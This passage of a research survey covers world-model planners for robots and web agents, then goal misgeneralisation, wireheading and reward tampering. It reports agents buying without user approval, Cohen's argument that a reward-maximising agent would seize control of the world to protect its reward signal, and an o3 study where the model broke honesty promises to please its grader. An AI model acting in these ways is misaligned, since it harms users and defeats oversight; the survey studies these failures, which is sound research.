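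The sampler therefore plays the same role as MuZero's policy prior, but more strictly, because the tree contains only actions that the sampler proposes. As a result, the robot can't discover a useful movement that the operator never made. A familiar movement can also be infeasible in a new situation, for instance when something heavy is in the way. Khorrambakht and colleagues say that the sampler reduces false predictions, but they give no figures for planning without it.

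The planner's reward can come from one of three sources: a tracker that measures an object's position, a network that compares the predicted image with a goal image, or a reward model that learns from videos that later frames are closer to the goal. The reward model worked best. When the task was to push a T-shaped block to the centre of a board, the planner got it within 2.5 cm in 69% of trials with the reward model and 52% with the tracker. The better of two policies that imitated demonstrations did so in 49%.

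However, these trials took place inside the learned world model, so success was judged with the same model the planner used to choose its actions. If the model wrongly predicts that the block slides smoothly, a plan that exploits this error counts as a success. The imitating policies could not search for such errors. The researchers also ran plans on the real robot but show these only as examples, so the size of the planner's advantage on a real table is unknown.

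The goals a robot can reach can change even when its actions have the same effects, so it may need to learn the two separately. *Recursive Self-Models* halved the largest movement a robot arm could make in a peg-insertion task. Every remaining movement had the same effect as before, so the world model was still correct, but some intermediate goals were now out of reach. A planner that learned from practice which goals it could reach completed 11 of 20 insertions, compared with 3 for one that relied on its unchanged world model. Across all six tasks, practice on the robot raised the first planner's successes from 26 to 64 out of 120.

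### Learning task progress separately from dynamics

Demonstrations can show a robot that it has to move a cup before opening a drawer, which a photograph of the open drawer doesn't show. They don't need to include the demonstrator's actions if the robot already knows what its own actions do. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained two models on different data. The first learned dynamics from recorded actions without task labels. The second learned from demonstrations of named tasks, without the actions, to predict what the scene should look like a little later. At each step, the second model proposes the next intermediate goal, and the planner uses the first model to find actions that reach it.

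They tested this in three simulated environments: pushing a block onto a target, doing ten kitchen tasks with a robot arm, and walking a four-legged robot to a named object. The simulator checked whether each attempt succeeded. For block pushing, the table gives the share of the target that the block covered.

| Method | Block pushing | Kitchen tasks | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan directly towards a goal image | 0.15 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
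| Search for intermediate goals as well | 0.41 | 5.3% | 29.3% |
| FF-JEPA, one predicted next goal | 0.82 | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| FF-JEPA, several sampled next goals | 0.76 | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Imitate demonstrations with actions | 0.86 | 94.5% | 65.2% |

The kitchen figures for the first two methods come from different starting positions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. With the same kind of dynamics model, knowing the next step made long tasks possible. FF-JEPA also kept much of its ability with a tenth of the demonstrations, which meant one to seven per kitchen task.

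In the walking task, when the robot got stuck against a wall, the version with one prediction kept proposing the same next goal, so the robot kept walking into the wall. The version that sampled a new goal each time eventually got free. The demonstrations presumably contained few examples of getting stuck, so the model had learned little about what progress looks like from there. *LaST0.5* (2026) describes the same mismatch. Progress mostly increases in expert demonstrations, while a robot acting on its own may stall or go backwards. Its robot follows a plan only while the predicted progress keeps rising, and otherwise compares several predicted futures and picks the best.

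The separation in FF-JEPA is less complete than the design suggests. About half of the walking data came from robots heading for goals, some of which were test objects, and the kitchen data came from a policy attempting tasks. Masip and colleagues tested only instructions that appeared in training. Their method learns how known tasks proceed, so someone still has to choose and demonstrate each one.

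Other recent systems divide the data in similar ways. *Expert-Play Contouring Control* (2026) learns dynamics from fast play and the route through a task from slow expert demonstrations, which lets the robot finish faster than the expert. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) trains a video model and then adds an estimate of progress, using labels that people or programs attached to completed tasks. *World Action Planner* (2026) adapted its world model to a real scene using ten failed attempts, which contain plenty of information about how objects move but don't show what success would look like. The model then correctly predicted a successful placement, which it had never seen in that scene.

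### Language models that predict the next page

In text and web tasks, an action might be "open the drawer" or a click on a button, and its result is mostly more text. A language model can predict such results from its general knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't include local details, such as which drawer holds the keys. In *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025), the agent collects these details as short sentences. After each episode, the language model reviews what happened and, without any change to its weights, writes down new facts that would have helped it predict rewards.

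The agent plans by asking the same language model for three things. It proposes actions, predicts what each would lead to (the next observation, the reward, and whether the episode ends), and estimates the value of the situations at the end of the search. With $\hat r$ as the predicted reward, $\hat o$ as the predicted observation and $\lambda$ as a small charge per step, each action scores

$$Q(o,a) = \hat r - \lambda + \gamma \hat V(\hat o)$$

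If the search considers four actions at each of three steps, the language model has to predict up to $4 + 16 + 64 = 84$ results before the agent takes one real action.

People gave the agent a description of the environment and a list of allowed actions, and the environment supplied the reward. The tests used text versions of a frozen lake with hidden holes, a small crafting game and household tasks, so the results don't show how the agent would do on a live website. In the three household environments, it needed about 8 steps per success, compared with about 24 for an agent that reasons without facts or lookahead. In the crafting game, an agent with the facts but no lookahead did equally well, so some of the benefit came from memory alone. The results also have large uncertainty. Holt and colleagues scaled the scores so that their agent's average was 100, and its 95% interval in one household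 environment was plus or minus 53.

The evaluation measured the agent's score but not how often its predictions were wrong. The agent learns where a hole is by falling into it, which ends the episode, and then recording the location. This works because the lake resets. On a shopping site, an agent that learned this way would have to pay for the wrong item before it could record the mistake.

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should do most of their practice inside learned models when real actions are slow, costly or dangerous. For computer use, the model would generate a working copy of an application, where a click on "Pay" looks real but moves no money. The agent would occasionally use the real system, and its experience there would correct both the agent and the model. The model would also predict what an action costs,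 so that the agent can try cheap actions first.

The paper argues persuasively that practising on somebody's bank account is risky, but it offers little evidence that agents trained on copies do better. Its experiment shows only that larger video models reach a lower training loss. Yang also acknowledges two obstacles. A copy can look identical to a website even though its version of what happens behind the screen, such as how a payment is processed, is a guess, and an agent may learn to exploit the copy's mistakes. For example, an agent could learn from a faulty copy that it can cancel any order, and then fail to cancel a real one.

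### When the website accepts a click that the user would not

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the agent buys it. The purchase was a legal action, since the website accepted the click, and it was feasible and had exactly the predicted effect. A perfect dynamics model would have predicted the charge to the user's card. But the agent did not have the user's permission, and the website has no record of what the user would have allowed.

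When a website accepts an unapproved purchase, the agent can wrongly learn that it doesn't need the user's approval. Safe action-model learning drops a possible precondition once the action succeeds without it, so if "the user has approved" is a possible precondition for buying, the first unapproved purchase that goes through will remove it. The method's guarantee still holds, because the website will accept every action that the model permits, but the guarantee doesn't protect the user from purchases they haven't approved.

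An agent can learn more about whether an action is reversible, since that depends partly on the environment. It can use a world model to search for actions that restore the earlier state. Removing an item from a basket undoes adding it, but an email can't be recalled once somebody has read it. Returning to the same screen doesn't prove that the underlying state has been restored. After a booking is cancelled, the account page may look the same as before, even though the airline has kept a fee and sold the seat to somebody else.

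Trial and error is a poor way for an agent to learn which actions can't be undone or which need the user's permission, because the first attempt may do the damage. The agent can instead use records of other people's mistakes, a simulated copy of the site, or a language model's general knowledge that payments are hard to undo. For permission, it can also ask. If one purchase in 50 is unwanted and costs the user €400, buying without asking loses €8 per purchase on average, so a short question is worthwhile before a purchase but not before sorting search results by price.

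The calculation depends on how often the user would object, which the agent can learn only from the user. People rarely write down in advance what an agent may do, and they tend to mention it after the agent has overstepped. If a user complains that the agent bought an unwanted flight, the agent must still work out whether the user objects to all purchases, expensive ones, or only that airline.

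## Cases where an agent infers the wrong goal

An agent can be wrong about what people want and still behave correctly until its circumstances change. If the flight-booking agent concludes that its user dislikes one airline, when the user objects to any purchase without permission, nobody will notice the mistake until the agent buys a ticket from another airline. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent still acts competently in a new situation, but it pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

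### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this failure in a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising one route. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

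The CoinRun agent's reward function was correct, but the agent scored badly on it when the coin was moved away from the end of the level. In every level it had trained on, reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward. Sutton and Barto warn of a different failure, in which a chess program rewarded for taking pieces learns to take them even if it loses the game. That program still scores well on the reward its designers wrote.

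An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so its raw success rate overstates how well it has learned to seek them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only 3.63 percentage points above the paper's baseline. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variation in the coin's position during training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. But both teams knew in advance which two explanations they had to separate. Varying the position also helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese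 that was initially always in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

Sometimes two possible goals fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half were useless.

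Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in such choices. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some of them on two different objects in turn, and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object, fitted per agent, predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never been trained to compare. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem, so the bias seems to depend on the task. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so an agent's latest reward is an incomplete guide to its goal.

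### Planning towards the wall

These agents were model-free and learned with PPO, a method that trains a policy together with a critic, or value network. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic in CoinRun had also learned the wrong goal. It gave high values to positions at the end of a level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on those values.

The agent's policy had learned to go right, but its critic had learned to value being at the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it. Planners such as MuZero also combine a policy prior with value estimates, so a similar disagreement could arise in them.

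A planner trained on the same levels could learn a reward model in which touching the wall gives 10 points, and this model would predict every training reward correctly. In a test level, the planner would predict the enemies' movements, find a safe route to the wall, and predict 10 points on arrival. If it still received rewards, the missing points would show that its reward model was wrong, and it could correct the model, as Sutton's program did when it failed to find a reward it had predicted. If it received no rewards after training, it would keep running to the wall.

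Improving the dynamics model wouldn't help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a planner with a biased reward model may misgeneralise more when it predicts the next state better, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. If better predictions raised the planner's chance of reaching the wall alive from 60% to 95%, it might not collect any more coins. This example is hypothetical, but it follows directly from how such a planner chooses its actions.

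Recent experiments with planners have tested related problems. *CausalDreamer* (2026) divides a world model's hidden state according to what the agent can control and what affects reward. Planning improved when the background or an object changed, but in entirely new environments it was not meaningfully better than acting at random, which is a failure of competence rather than a wrongly inferred goal. The division wouldn't obviously separate the coin from the wall, since both predicted reward equally well in training.

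*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when agents set themselves intermediate targets, an estimator that rejects bad targets also reduces goal misgeneralisation. This should help when a target is impossible to reach, but probably not in CoinRun, where the wall is reachable.

### When the reward signal becomes the goal

Varying the levels works because it breaks the link between the wall and the reward. However the levels vary, the reward stays linked to the signal that delivers it, because the agent learns from that signal in every level. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne based a 2022 argument on this, and Cohen explains it in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

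The argument starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, two explanations fit all of the agent's experience:

- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

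An agent can test the two explanations by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the first explanation. After that, an agent that maximises reward has no reason to improve the world, except where this helps it control what the camera sees. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls manipulating the measurement in this way *wireheading*. A better reward function doesn't prevent it, because the agent interferes with the measurement of whatever the designers chose to reward.

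Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and controlling the camera would bring a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra 0.4 per step adds up to 40. If the agent assigns the camera explanation a probability of 1%, the test is worth at most 0.4, and the agent shouldn't give up 1 point of reward to run it. With a discount factor of 0.999, the gain is 400 and the test is worth up to 4.

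Cohen concludes that the agent's best plan would be to take over the world and use all available resources to protect the signal, because once it controls the camera, any remaining chance of losing that control is worth reducing, even from one in a million to one in ten million.

### Six assumptions

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists the six assumptions behind this conclusion and estimates how likely each is to fail. Cohen deliberately makes the estimates generous to the optimist, and they apply to extremely advanced agents whose developers don't try to avoid the problem. For example, Cohen gives a 10% chance that the first assumption fails for at least 5% of such agents.

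| Assumption | Cohen's estimate that it fails | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | 10%, for at least 5% of agents | Narrow tasks that need no hypotheses about reward |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows what is worth finding out | 40%, for at least 40% | Pessimistic agents, and agents kept close to imitating people |
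| It has no strong bias against the signal explanation | 25%, for at least 35% | Agents that see only a small artificial world |
| Testing the explanations is cheap | 30%, for at least 30% | Short planning horizons, and agents that have stopped learning |
| What theory can't rule out is probably possible for an agent with enough actions | 15%, for at least 10% | Agents sealed in a room with their operator |
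| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest for control | 5%, for at least 1% | Agents that are not far above human ability |

The third assumption looks the most doubtful. Cohen accepts that it probably fails for a chess agent, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than an explanation involving Earth, a computer and a memory cell. He expects it to hold for agents that need a detailed model of the real world anyway. The first assumption could also fail. The CoinRun agent had the information to consider both the coin and the wall, but it learned to pursue one without any test to tell them apart. An agent that has learned to pursue "the number on the box" in the same way may never consider the camera.

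Agents that write down hypotheses and test them, like those that play ARC-AGI-3, come closer to what Cohen describes. But Twin's goal predicate takes a board as input, so it can't express a guess about the software that keeps the score. The fifth assumption also depends heavily on the available actions, since a coding agent with internet access can reach far more outside its task than an Atari agent that can only move a joystick.

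Trainers could hold paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could then learn that its reward is "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button that cancels it". Each correction makes this camera-based explanation more complicated, which might eventually rule it out, but Cohen leaves open whether this could work.

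### Judging plans by the present reward function

A different remedy changes how the agent evaluates its plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. To address the first, it proposes *current-RF optimization*, in which the agent scores every predicted future with the reward function it has now.

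The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The designers want it to gather diamonds, so each diamond counts +1 and each rock −1. Special tiles let the agent flip the sign of these rewards. The agent could therefore plan to flip the reward for rocks and then gather five of them. An ordinary agent predicts the rewards it would receive after the flip, gets +5, and favors the plan. A current-RF agent scores the same five rocks with the current reward function, at −1 each, gets −5, and rejects the plan.

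In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report that the ordinary agent tampered in their experiments and the current-RF agent didn't. Those agents were model-free, but the principle is easy to build into a planner because a planner already scores predicted futures.

Cohen objects that this solves the less important problem, since a planner that knows its reward function doesn't need to model it as changeable. The function's inputs are harder to protect. If the reward function takes a camera image, the agent can still raise its score under the current function by putting paper in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues propose a second design principle for that case and show that the two principles together remove the incentive to tamper with either the function or its inputs. Cohen argues that the second principle requires a known environment,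 which nobody can supply for the real world.

Current-RF optimization also can't correct a goal that the agent has already learned wrongly. A planner that had learned to value the wall in CoinRun would judge every plan by whether it reached the wall, including plans to let somebody change the planner's goal.

### Does training on reward make reward the aim?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, questions whether agents trained on reward will aim at it. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner argues that expecting them to do so requires premises too narrow to apply to powerful future agents.

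Reward can shape an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal. For example, a model-free robot might get a reward whenever it puts a cup away. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognising cups and gripping handles. The robot has never pressed the button that delivers the reward, so training has not strengthened any tendency to press it.

Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to find out what earns points and the rest to earn them. Cohen regards this as deliberate reward-seeking and expects an agent that has learned the strategy to consider using it in other settings. The example shows that some tasks require an agent to investigate where reward comes from, but not that the agent will look beyond the game for the answer.

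An agent that plans with a reward model is a harder case for Turner's view, because it chooses its actions by predicted reward. The same forum question cites a commenter, gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This is true of planners by design, but what a planner does still depends on what its reward model has learned. It will put cups away if the model predicts a reward of +1 for a cup in the cupboard, or press the button if the model predicts +1 for pressing it.

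An R-max agent treats every untried action as promising, so it will eventually press a button that raises its reward, and its model will then record that pressing the button is rewarded. *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a gridworld designed around this danger, in which one tile lets the agent replace all its future rewards with a number around $10^{16}$. Once an agent's model includes the effect of the tile, the reward it predicts from using the tile far exceeds any ordinary reward.

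*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents on gridworld puzzles involving keys and doors, using a reward with an upper limit. When the agents could also take an action that tampered with the reward, only 2 of 80 training runs solved the first puzzle, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. On a harder puzzle, no runs out of 20 succeeded with tampering available, against a predicted 6, while all 20 succeeded without it. Limiting the reward therefore didn't remove the incentive to tamper. But tampering was a single action that the agents could stumble on, whereas Cohen's argument requires an agent to suspect that tampering is possible and plan for it.

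### Language models and their graders

Unlike the planners in Cohen's argument, language models have usually read about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they don't have to discover that a grader exists. They also normally choose words and actions directly, without searching through a separate reward model. Evidence about language models therefore shows what training on reward can produce, but it doesn't test Cohen's argument.

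Some of this evidence comes from incidents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

A case report like this can show that a behaviour occurs and how it unfolded, but not how common it is, because investigators study incidents where something went wrong. The three investigators also had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did, and they had six days at OpenAI to do it. Most importantly, an incident doesn't show how the same agents would have acted if they had believed something else about the scoring. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell an agent that follows its grader from one that pursues another goal by the same means.

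Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made this comparison by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

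$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer not-}f) \;-\; R(\text{grader prefers not-}f,\ \text{users prefer } f)$$

A positive result means that the model favors the grader over the other parties. The documents must describe parties whose wishes conflict, because in earlier trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

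They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were reversed. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while the balance between other parties changed comparatively little.

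The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The model could therefore behave honestly, but it did so mainly when it expected a reward for it.

These results apply to the coding environments that Højmark and colleagues tested and to models without safety training. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification.

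Højmark and colleagues doubt that the remedy for CoinRun, moving the coin, would work here. It penalised agents that ran to the wall, but a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward in every new training environment. If developers penalise the model for breaking promises, it may learn only that graders now check for broken promises.
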